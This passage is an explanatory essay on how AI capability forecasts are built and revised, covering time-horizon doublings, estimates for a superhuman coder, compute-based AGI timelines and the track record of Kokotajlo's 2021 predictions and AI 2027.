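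Forecasters still have to decide which point on a trend corresponds to a milestone, and they can disagree enormously. Lifland's median estimate of the time horizon a superhuman coder would need was ten years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Increasing the time horizon from one month to ten years takes about seven doublings, or just over two years even at the fast rate METR found in November 2026.

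Forecasts based on computing power don't use a list of capabilities either, but they also change a lot when they include AI's effect on research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Tom Davidson added this effect in 2023 to a forecast based on the computing power AGI might need, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

A forecast that dates each event separately also remains useful if the events happen in a different order. In 2021, Kokotajlo published predictions for the next five years. US restrictions on chip exports to China and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy both came well before their predicted dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* still judged the forecast remarkably accurate, because these early events did not invalidate the other predictions. Altman's three predictions are also dated separately, so one could be wrong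 without invalidating the others.

Adding up the full lengths of the stages overestimates the total time, because the stages overlap. The reversals seen so far don't undermine the forecasts in AI 2027 and its successors. Mathematical discovery came before dependable agents, and the ability to run a business is late, but neither chain includes those abilities. The forecast dates for superintelligence would be badly wrong if faster AI research did little to improve other abilities.
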